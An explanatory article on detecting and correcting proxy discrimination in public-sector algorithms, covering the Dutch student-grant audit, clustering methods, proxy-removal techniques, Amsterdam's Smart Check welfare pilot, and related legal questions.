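The Dutch auditors used group totals instead of estimating any individual's origin. DUO, the student-grant agency, asked Statistics Netherlands, which can look up people's country of birth and origin in population registers, for figures on grant recipients in five separate years. Statistics Netherlands analysed the data in a secure environment and released only totals, so neither DUO nor the auditors learned any student's background. It rounded the totals to the nearest ten and left out groups of fewer than ten people.

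The office broke the 2014 figures down by four types of education, five age groups and eight distances, which makes 160 combinations with an average of about 1,550 students each. Rounding hardly matters for groups of that size, but it can greatly distort the shares in small ones. If the office reports that 20 of 50 students have a migration background, the true share could be anywhere from 28% to 53%.

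The totals are strong evidence of a disparity because they come from official records rather than guesses. They are less useful for testing whether a feature predicts misuse within each group, because DUO's random checks provide few cases, and sorting those by origin and distance would leave most groups too small to publish. The totals also use the office's own categories, which count a student whose grandparents came from Morocco as Dutch if the student's parents were born in the Netherlands. Country of birth doesn't reveal religion either.

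Access to such figures is the main limitation. Holstege and colleagues report that public bodies can occasionally obtain them but private organisations cannot. A bank therefore could not have done the same audit, and a student's lawyer would have needed DUO's cooperation.

### Searching for disadvantaged clusters

Holstege and colleagues then audited DUO's hand-written score again without using data on origin. They adapted hierarchical bias-aware clustering, an algorithm that Joanna Misztal-Radecka and Bipin Indurkhya had developed for recommendation systems. It learns groupings from the data but needs no record of ethnicity or misuse:

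1. Choose a measure of disadvantage. Here it was 1 for a student with a high-risk score and 0 for anyone else.
2. Set aside 20% of the students for a later test, and put the rest in a single cluster.
3. Pick the cluster in which the measure varies most, out of those not yet tried. With a yes-or-no measure, this is the cluster whose share of high-risk students is closest to half.
4. Split it in two by putting students with similar features together.
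5. Keep the split if both parts are large enough.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until no cluster can be split further or the algorithm reaches a set number of rounds.
7. Assign each student from the reserved 20% to the most similar cluster, and test whether the clusters' high-risk rates differ among these students.

The algorithm also requires one part of a split to have an average at least as high as the original cluster's. This condition has no effect because the original average always lies between the averages of the two parts.

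The data covered 298,882 students, 248,649 of them from 2014 and the rest from 2019. The researchers left out 34,050 students from 2014 whose risk was "unknown" and found three clusters among that year's remaining students. They used the official totals to estimate how many students in each cluster had a non-European background.

| Students in the cluster | Number | High-risk score | Non-European background |
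|---|---|---|---|
| At university, mostly far from their parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| Mostly in higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| More often in vocational education and close to their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

The cluster with the most high-risk scores also had the largest share of students with a non-European background. The background figures in the last column come from Statistics Netherlands. Without them, the clustering would have shown only that vocational students who lived near their parents got high scores, which anyone could have learned by reading DUO's formula. The method would be more informative if the system were undisclosed or if the clusters used features that were not part of the score.

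Clustering can also miss a group entirely. The researchers considered minimum cluster sizes from 5,000 to 30,000, so a community of 2,000 students could not have formed its own cluster. The 2014 analysis also left out students whose parents' address was unknown, such as some refugees.

### When clustering raises false alarms

Holstege and colleagues tested the method on simulated data sets, each with 1,000 people in five groups. In some, the measure of disadvantage had the same average in every group, so any difference the method found was a false alarm. The method found substantial differences when they tested the same people they had used to form the clusters, but these vanished when they tested people they had set aside.

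Testing many clusters causes further false alarms. With five independent tests at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so with five tests, a difference in any cluster must be significant at the 1% level to count. In the simulations, this kept false alarms at or below 5%, but it also made the method more likely to miss real differences.

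A subtler problem arises when the measure is a trained model's own prediction. The researchers trained models on outcomes that were equally common in every group, but the predictions still differed between clusters because a model always picks up some chance patterns, and a standard test often reported bias. They recommend comparing the result with a permutation test, which repeatedly shuffles the outcomes to show how large a difference chance alone can produce. A chance pattern isn't evidence that the model learned a real difference between groups, but it can still lead the office to flag one cluster more often than another, so whether the original result is a false alarm depends on which of these the auditor is asking about.

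### Choosing between them

| Method | Cost | Privacy | What it can prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating from names and addresses | Low where surname tables or a classifier exist | Creates an ethnicity estimate for every person | A disparity, if the auditor knows the estimate's errors and how they relate to the flags |
| Totals from a statistics office | Requires the cooperation of two public bodies | The auditor sees only rounded totals | A disparity by officially recorded origin, but little about small groups |
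| Clustering | Low, since the software is free | Uses no ethnicity data | That a system treats some combinations of features differently, but not which ethnic groups are affected |

Official totals are clearly the best choice for a public agency in a country with good population registers. A private company in the EU could start with clustering, which may show where to look, but it would need some information about ethnicity to establish discrimination.

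A small voluntary survey might be enough. If the benefit office asked 200 random claimants about their ethnicity and all of them answered, it could measure the 50-point gap between B and A to within about 16 points. A survey this small couldn't detect a gap of two or three points. But the office could compare the answers with estimates based on names, see whom the estimates misclassify, and correct them for the other 800 claimants.

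## Can a proxy be removed without losing accuracy?

The accuracy lost by removing a proxy depends on why the feature predicts the outcome. In the original example of the 1,000 claimants, people whose surname has two spellings have more recorded errors only because more of them belong to group B. An office that checks the 200 people with varying spellings finds 22 errors, while one that checks 200 people at random finds about 14. If the office stops using the spelling, it misses about eight errors that it found only because the spelling indicates group membership. In the variant of the example, a varying spelling also adds 4 percentage points to the error rate in both groups, so deleting the feature also removes useful information that group membership doesn't provide.

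*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* quotes Barocas and Selbst's conclusion that the only way to keep decisions from systematically disadvantaging protected groups is to make all decisions less accurate. That is true of the original example, at least as long as the office has no better data and trusts its records. It is too pessimistic for the variant, where a developer can separate the useful part of the feature from the rest. The methods for doing this apply to trained models. In a hand-written rule, such as DUO's score for student grants, an official can change the points.

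### Deleting the feature

Deleting the proxy is the simplest method and the usual one in American lending. Black and colleagues found that lenders first rate each model's risk and most closely examine the models that directly affect customers, such as those that approve loans or set prices.

An employer can measure how much accuracy a proxy adds by training a model with and without it and comparing the results on test data. If the proxy doesn't improve accuracy, there is no statistical reason to keep it, as *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) observes. The comparison holds only while future employees resemble the past ones in the data.

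In the variant, a model without the spelling predicts a 7.8% risk for everyone. Its squared errors add up to 71.9, compared with 70.6 for the model that uses the spelling. The office also misses a sign that letters may be going to the wrong person.

Deleting the protected characteristic itself has even less predictable effects. *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (2021) tested this on four policy problems. Deletion narrowed the disparities somewhat in models for school crowdfunding and student outcomes, but did not eliminate them. It also made the student outcomes model moderately less accurate in its top-ranked cases. It made no difference to a model for housing safety. Deleting race made a model for prisoners' mental health slightly less fair on average, possibly because a model with access to race can learn patterns specific to the minority.

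### Averaging out the group

A developer can instead give the model the protected characteristic during training and remove it when the model makes predictions. Pope and Sydnor proposed this for statistical profiling in general, and actuaries later developed the same idea for insurance prices. The method adds information that the law restricts, but it means the spelling no longer has to stand in for a person's group, so the model can learn what the spelling contributes by itself.

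Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices*, set out the mathematics. Let *μ*(*x*, *g*) be the best prediction for someone with feature *x* in group *g*. A model that never receives the group predicts

*μ*(*x*) = Σ *μ*(*x*, *g*) *P*(*g* | *x*),

where the sum runs over the groups. The term *P*(*g* | *x*) is the chance that someone with this feature belongs to group *g*, so the model infers group membership even though nobody programmed it to. The corrected prediction replaces that term with a fixed share, *P**(*g*), which is the same for everyone:

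*μ**(*x*) = Σ *μ*(*x*, *g*) *P**(*g*).

The usual choice for *P** is each group's share of the population. In the variant, people with varying spellings have an error rate of 9% in A and 19% in B, and everyone else has rates of 5% and 15%. The two formulas then give these predictions:

| Spelling | Group never used | Group averaged out |
|---|---|---|
| Varies | 0.4 × 9% + 0.6 × 19% = 15% | 0.8 × 9% + 0.2 × 19% = 11% |
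| Matches | 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 15% = 6% | 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 15% = 7% |

The gap shrinks from 9 points to 4, which is what the spelling itself adds. Both sets of predictions add up to the 78 errors in the files. The squared prediction errors rise from 70.6 to 71.0, so averaging out keeps 69% of the improvement that deletion would lose.

If the spelling is the only feature, the correction doesn't change who gets flagged, because claimants with that spelling still have the higher score, 11%, which is above a threshold of 10%. The order changes only when the score also depends on other features. Suppose a fifth of claimants send in their forms late, which is unrelated to group or spelling and makes an error 6 percentage points more likely, while the overall error rates stay the same. The office can check 100 people and picks at random among those with equal scores.

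| Treatment of the spelling | Errors the office can expect to find | Share of B checked | Share of A checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used as it is | 16.2 | 30% | 5% |
| Group averaged out | 14.4 | 15% | 9% |
| Deleted | 12.6 | 10% | 10% |

The correction reduces the spelling's weight from 9 points to 4, so late forms now rank above it instead of below. The office finds about two fewer errors and makes half as many checks on group B. Pope and Sydnor tested their method on data from an American programme that predicts which unemployed people will need help finding work. They report that the method eliminated proxy effects and predicted better than a model without the disputed variables.

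After averaging, the predictions do not always add up to the right total. If a varying spelling added 14 points in B and only 4 in A, the corrected predictions would add up to 82 errors, but the files contain 90. An insurer in that position would collect too little money. Lindholm and colleagues note that a different choice of *P** can fix this. In the example, treating B as 26.7% of the population instead of 20% brings the total back to 90.

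Averaging out also leaves some large disparities unchanged. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) states that it changes nothing when the outcome is unrelated to the group among people with the same features. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022) describes an insurance example of this kind and considers it free of discrimination. The claimant model that uses irregular pay also meets this condition, because irregular pay fully explains the difference in errors. It flags 60% of B and 10% of A both before and after the correction, so equalizing the flag rates requires another method.

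A practical obstacle is that the developer must know which group everyone in the training data belongs to. Lindholm and colleagues built a neural network that needs this information for only some people. It uses the permitted features to calculate a price for each possible group, and learns to predict a person's group where it is missing. On synthetic insurance data, it was about as accurate as an ordinary network when the group data was complete. When much of the group data was missing, it did far better than an ordinary network trained only on the complete records. An insurer could therefore collect group data by surveying only some of its customers.

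### Giving every group the same distribution

Another approach is to change the feature before the model receives it. Sharma gives an example from lending. The length of someone's credit history helps predict repayment but also reveals age, since only older people can have a 40-year history. A lender could cap the feature at, say, 15 years. All longer histories would then be recorded as 15 years, but the model could still distinguish new borrowers from experienced ones.

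Michael Feldman and colleagues proposed a more general repair in 2015. The developer ranks people within their own group and gives those at the same rank the same new value. For example, if the median distance to the parents' home is 3 km in group B and 21 km in group A, the person in the middle of each group might get a value of 12 km. Distance then has the same distribution in both groups, so it can't be used to infer which group someone belongs to, but it can still be used to identify people who live unusually near their parents for their group.

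This works badly for a yes-or-no feature, which has no values in between. To make varying spellings equally common in both groups, at 20%, the office would have to enter a false variation for 80 members of A and hide a real one for 80 members of B. In the variant, the repaired spelling would raise the error rate by 2 points instead of 4. Checking the 200 people now marked as varying would find about 19 errors, compared with 30 before the repair and 16 at random. The office would check 20% of each group, but it would visit some people because of a variation it had made up.

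### Adversarial training and concept erasure

Developers of neural networks can build the pressure against proxies into the training. In adversarial training, which Brian Zhang, Blake Lemoine and Margaret Mitchell applied to this problem in 2018, a second model called the adversary tries to guess each person's group from the first model's output. The first model adjusts its weights to minimise

prediction error − *λ* × adversary's error,

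so it gains from being accurate and from leaving the adversary confused. The number *λ* sets how much accuracy the developer will give up.

For the claimants, a high *λ* would remove useful information along with the proxy. If people with varying spellings get a different score from everyone else, the adversary can use it to predict that they belong to B. The model can prevent this completely only by giving everyone the same score, which also loses the 4 points that the spelling really adds. A milder version gives the adversary the true outcome as well, so it penalises the model only for what its output reveals about the group beyond what the outcome already reveals.

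Demographic information can remain in a network even when the adversarial classifier used in training can't detect it. Yanai Elazar and Yoav Goldberg showed in 2018 that, after that classifier had failed, a new one could still recover writers' demographic traits from the network's internal representation of their texts.

Linear concept erasure gives a firmer but narrower guarantee. It changes a model's internal vectors so that no linear classifier can detect the group. Nora Belrose and colleagues proved in 2023 that this happens exactly when the average vector is the same for every group, and found the smallest change that achieves it. The edit that Karvonen and Marks made to hiring models belongs to the same family. But groups with equal averages can still differ in other ways. In the earlier example of a minority who mostly live 2 to 5 km from their parents, a decision tree could largely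 separate the groups by splitting at 2 km and 5 km. If a model has only one feature, erasing the group means deleting that feature, because there is no other direction to keep.

### Searching among equally accurate models

It may be possible to reduce a disparity without removing or changing any feature. Training usually involves chance, such as the order in which the program reads the records, so training the same kind of model twice can produce two models that are equally accurate overall but make different mistakes. The Rashomon set is the collection of all models whose error is within a small margin of the best one's. A developer who trains only one model is picking at random from this set, and *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) points out that a model picked at random may be much more discriminatory than the least discriminatory one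 in the set.

Sceptics in the financial industry object that a search for a less discriminatory model could go on forever, since the next one might always be better. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) offers a rule for when to stop. The developer decides in advance what another model costs to train and what a given reduction in the disparity is worth, and stops when the expected reduction from one more model no longer justifies the cost. The developer can't know the expected reduction, so the paper's algorithm calculates an upper limit on it from the models trained so far. The limit also allows for luck, since the model with the smallest measured disparity may have come out ahead partly because of the particular people in the test data.

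On public credit and housing data, the benefit of training another model fell to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models, and in several cases it was tiny after fewer than ten. This answers the objection that the search would be endless, but the remaining disparity may still be large. Suppose equally accurate models have gaps spread evenly between 10 and 20 points (invented figures). The best of ten models will have an expected gap of 10.9 points, and the best of 60 a gap of 10.2. More retraining would narrow the gap very little and never bring it below 10 points. To get below 10, the developer would have to change the features or the labels.

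Some models have a single best solution, so retraining them produces no alternatives to search. With a linear regression on the 1,000 claimants, the office would get the same coefficient every time it trained on the same files. Retraining helps most when a complex model has many features that can replace one another and some are weaker proxies than others.

### Sharma's feature adjuster

In November 2026, Sharma published a method that repairs one feature at a time and doesn't need to know anyone's group once training is over. It adds a correction to the proxy feature, *x*, which a trained function *g* calculates from the person's other features, *o*:

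adjusted feature = *x* + *g*(*o*).

Training looks for the function that minimises

*D*(*x* + *g*(*o*), group) + *λ* × size of the corrections.

*D*, the measure from the distributional proxy test, is the group's share of the people in the band of values where the group is most concentrated. The second term keeps the corrections small, so the feature stays close to its original value. A small *λ* allows large corrections and removes more of the proxy.

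Training proceeds in tiny steps, but a tiny change in someone's value usually leaves them in the same band, and *D* stays the same. Sharma therefore spreads each person over several neighbouring bands and replaces the maximum with a smooth formula that approximates it, so that every small correction has a measurable effect on *D*.

The method relies on complex proxies to remove a simple one. The other features must together give some idea of who belongs to the group, or *g* could not shift the right people's values. For this reason, two of the 20 other features in Sharma's synthetic test gave information about group membership. Four more helped to predict the outcome, and the rest were noise. The group made up a fifth of the population.

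The table shows results for the three versions of the feature that failed the proxy test and were strongly predictive. The gain is how much the feature raises the final model's AUC compared with deleting it. Sharma tried both a neural network and a set of decision trees as adjusters.

| Highest group share, original feature | Gain, original | After neural network: share | Gain kept | After trees: share | Gain kept |
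|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 0.051 | 0.45 | 88% | 0.24 | 85% |
| 0.89 | 0.042 | 0.45 | 81% | 0.28 | 90% |
| 0.95 | 0.044 | 0.40 | 68% | 0.27 | 79% |

All the adjusted features passed the test at the required Bayes factor of 19. At a Bayes factor of 3, where the threshold is 0.43, two of the neural network's three adjusted features would fail. Features that predicted little to begin with kept between 39% and 137% of their gain after adjustment. These percentages mean very little, because the gains were at most 0.012 and each result is the median of only three runs.

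Sharma also tried the method on California census data, with a model that predicts whether someone earns over $50,000. In this test, the feature was education, which counts as a proxy for the category "some other race" at a Bayes factor of 3. The model's AUC was 0.896 with education and 0.887 without it. The next table shows the intermediate results.

| Version of the education feature | Bayes factor | AUC gain over deletion |
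|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.16 | 0.0102 |
| Neural network, *λ* = 0.2 | 2.40 | 0.0091 |
| Neural network, *λ* = 0.05 | 1.45 | 0.0079 |
| Neural network, *λ* = 0.001 | 1.23 | 0.0052 |
| Trees, *λ* = 0.05 | 1.38 | 0.0077 |
| Random noise, moderate | 2.61 | 0.0011 |
| Random noise, strong | 1.83 | −0.0003 |
| Deleted | 0.97 | 0 |

With *λ* at 0.05, education kept about three-quarters of its value to the model and only weakly indicated group membership. Adding random noise worked much worse because it distorted everyone's education data, whereas the adjuster makes larger changes where they matter. However, even deleting education altogether lowered accuracy by only about 0.01.

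The final model may also stay accurate by undoing the correction. It receives both the adjusted feature and the other features that *g* used to calculate the correction, so a flexible enough model could work out the correction, subtract it and recover the original feature. If both the adjuster and the final model were linear, this would happen automatically and every prediction would stay the same. Decision trees can undo the correction only approximately, but this may still explain some of the retained accuracy. Sharma measures how much the adjusted feature reveals by itself, which doesn't show whether the model now flags the groups more equally. A lender would have to check that separately.

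The objective also contains no information about outcomes, so the adjuster can't distinguish education's own effect on earnings from its value as a sign of ethnicity, which averaging out tries to do. The adjuster handles one feature and one group at a time, and Sharma acknowledges that several features that each pass the test can together reveal the group. It needs actual or estimated group data for training. All the evidence so far comes from Sharma, who works for a lending company with a commercial interest in the method.

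### Amsterdam's Smart Check

All these results come from worked examples or existing data sets, but Amsterdam tested a correction on people who were applying for welfare. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a trained model to select which applications its investigators should examine, as caseworkers had done until then. It hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors. The city disclosed several versions of the model to journalists. Lighthouse Reports analysed them, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the project.

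The city had trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. Its 15 features included earlier benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. In the first test, which had no consequences for anyone, the model was still 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one.

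The city measured this as the share of everyone in a group whom the model wrongly flagged. The first model looks different on other measures.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people with nothing wrong | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

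Dutch applicants fared worse on the last measure because the model's flags on them were more often mistaken. The city chose the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

To correct the model, the city changed how much each old case counted in training. It gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose applications had deserved investigation and more to those whose applications had not, and did the reverse for Western applicants. A standard formula for such weights is

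weight = *P*(group) × *P*(label) / *P*(group and label).

In the original example of the 1,000 claimants, this gives each recorded error in B a weight of 0.47 and each one in A a weight of 1.4. Both groups then have a weighted error rate of 7%, as do people with varying spellings and people with matching ones, so spelling no longer helps the model predict errors.

On the test data, reweighting gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same share of wrongful flags, as the city wanted. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap between the two groups in how often a flag was mistaken grew, and so did a disadvantage for full-time parents, which the city had not looked for. When groups' true rates differ, an imperfect model can't close every kind of gap between them, but a model that makes fewer mistakes can narrow several at once.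 Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the conflict when it says that reducing one kind of gap always increases another in such cases.

The city's Participation Council, which represents benefit recipients, had opposed the experiment from the start. It argued that checking everyone with an algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that a correction for nationality could leave migrant women, or migrant women in certain postcodes, no better off.

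In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the corrected model. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others. It was also 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, although the first version had been biased against men. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was hardly better at finding applications that deserved investigation.

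The model probably produced the extra flags because its threshold was too low for live applications. More than half the cases in the training data had deserved investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of real applicants. The city could have raised the threshold. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and chance may have contributed. If the model wrongly flagged 15% of 800 men, for example, a rate 22% higher would mean 18.3% of 800 women. The standard error of that difference is about 1.9 percentage points, so a gap of 3.3 points would be only weak evidence of a real difference. The applicants in 2023 may also have differed from those in the old files, in which case weights calculated from those files would no longer fit.

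It is also unclear how the model compared with caseworkers during the pilot. The Pulitzer Center says a caseworker reviewed each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports says the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, which made a direct comparison impossible.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, stopped the Smart Check pilot in November 2023. A few months later, he told the city council that an algorithm with so much bias would have been very difficult to justify. The project manager had wanted another year or so to improve it. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consultancy. *Researchworthiness*, Smart Check's official entry in the public Algorithm Register, lists the algorithm as out of use but still describes it as fairer and more effective than staff.

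Amsterdam went back to caseworkers, who in the city's own tests were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch citizens. Stopping the model was reasonable because it had failed at both of its aims, but the city has not corrected the process that replaced it. The pilot is good evidence that a correction can succeed on old cases and fail on new ones. It is weaker evidence against correcting proxies in general, because the model also had a poor threshold and unreliable labels.

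### When biased labels make a correction look costly

Amsterdam admitted that its staff had to use their own judgement when labelling a case as worth investigating. If staff judge one group more harshly, the labels distort both the training and the test a developer uses to measure how much accuracy a correction loses.

In one version of the 1,000-claimant example, both groups make errors equally often but inspectors missed most of group A's. Dropping the spelling then loses no real accuracy, because people with varying spellings make no more errors than anyone else. Measured against recorded errors, however, dropping it lowers the AUC from 0.56 to 0.5, and the office appears to lose eight of the 22 errors it would have found.

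An office can't detect the effect of label bias by testing more carefully on its own files. Ceccon and colleagues could measure it because they had introduced the bias themselves and kept test data without it. An office would need a random sample of cases, investigated equally thoroughly in both groups, like the random checks at DUO. Without such a sample, a small loss of measured accuracy is a poor reason to reject a correction.

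Biased labels can also make a correction too weak. Averaging out the group removes only the part of a feature's weight that depends on the group. In the earlier feedback example, extra checks made the spelling seem to predict errors even within group A. Averaging out the group in a linear model trained on those files would leave 6 of the 9 points, although the spelling has no real effect.

### Legal objections to using group data

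Every method uses the protected characteristic at some stage, except deleting a feature that everyone already agrees is a proxy, and the legal risk depends largely on which stage. Feldman's repair requires each applicant's group when the decision is made, and two people who live equally far from their parents can get different values because one belongs to group B. That is hard to distinguish from treating them differently because of ethnicity. Averaging out, reweighting, adversarial training and Sharma's adjuster use the characteristic only in training, so the finished model gives two people with identical features identical scores whatever their group. A model search uses it only to compare finished models.

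Defenders of these methods argue that a model which never receives an applicant's group doesn't classify anyone by it. Critics can reply that the developer still chose the model because of its effect on particular groups, which resembles the motive that American courts look for. Sharma concedes that nobody has settled whether such methods are lawful. The closest Supreme Court case is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven had thrown out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because too few Black candidates had passed. The court held that this was disparate treatment, since the city lacked strong evidence that it would otherwise have been liable for disparate impact. It added that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. By analogy, a correction made during development is safer than one made after applicants have received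 their scores.

American lawyers also disagree about whether a company has to look for a less discriminatory model. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) says legal scholars have established a duty to search for less discriminatory alternatives in many contexts. Hays and colleagues find the law less settled. In 2020, the federal housing department said companies need not accept "materially greater costs" for an alternative, and in 2023 it said some extra cost would not rule out an alternative. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau once encouraged lenders to search, but it has since finalised a rule removing disparate impact from the lending regulation. Black and colleagues note that the rule doesn't settle whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act itself covers disparate impact, and that courts have consistently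 found it does.

In the EU, the main difficulty is getting and keeping the sensitive data. The AI Act's new exception requires an organisation to delete this data once it has corrected the bias, so an office that retrains its model every year would have to collect it again or justify keeping it. Lindholm and colleagues' network would make this easier, because it requires group membership for only some of the people in the files.
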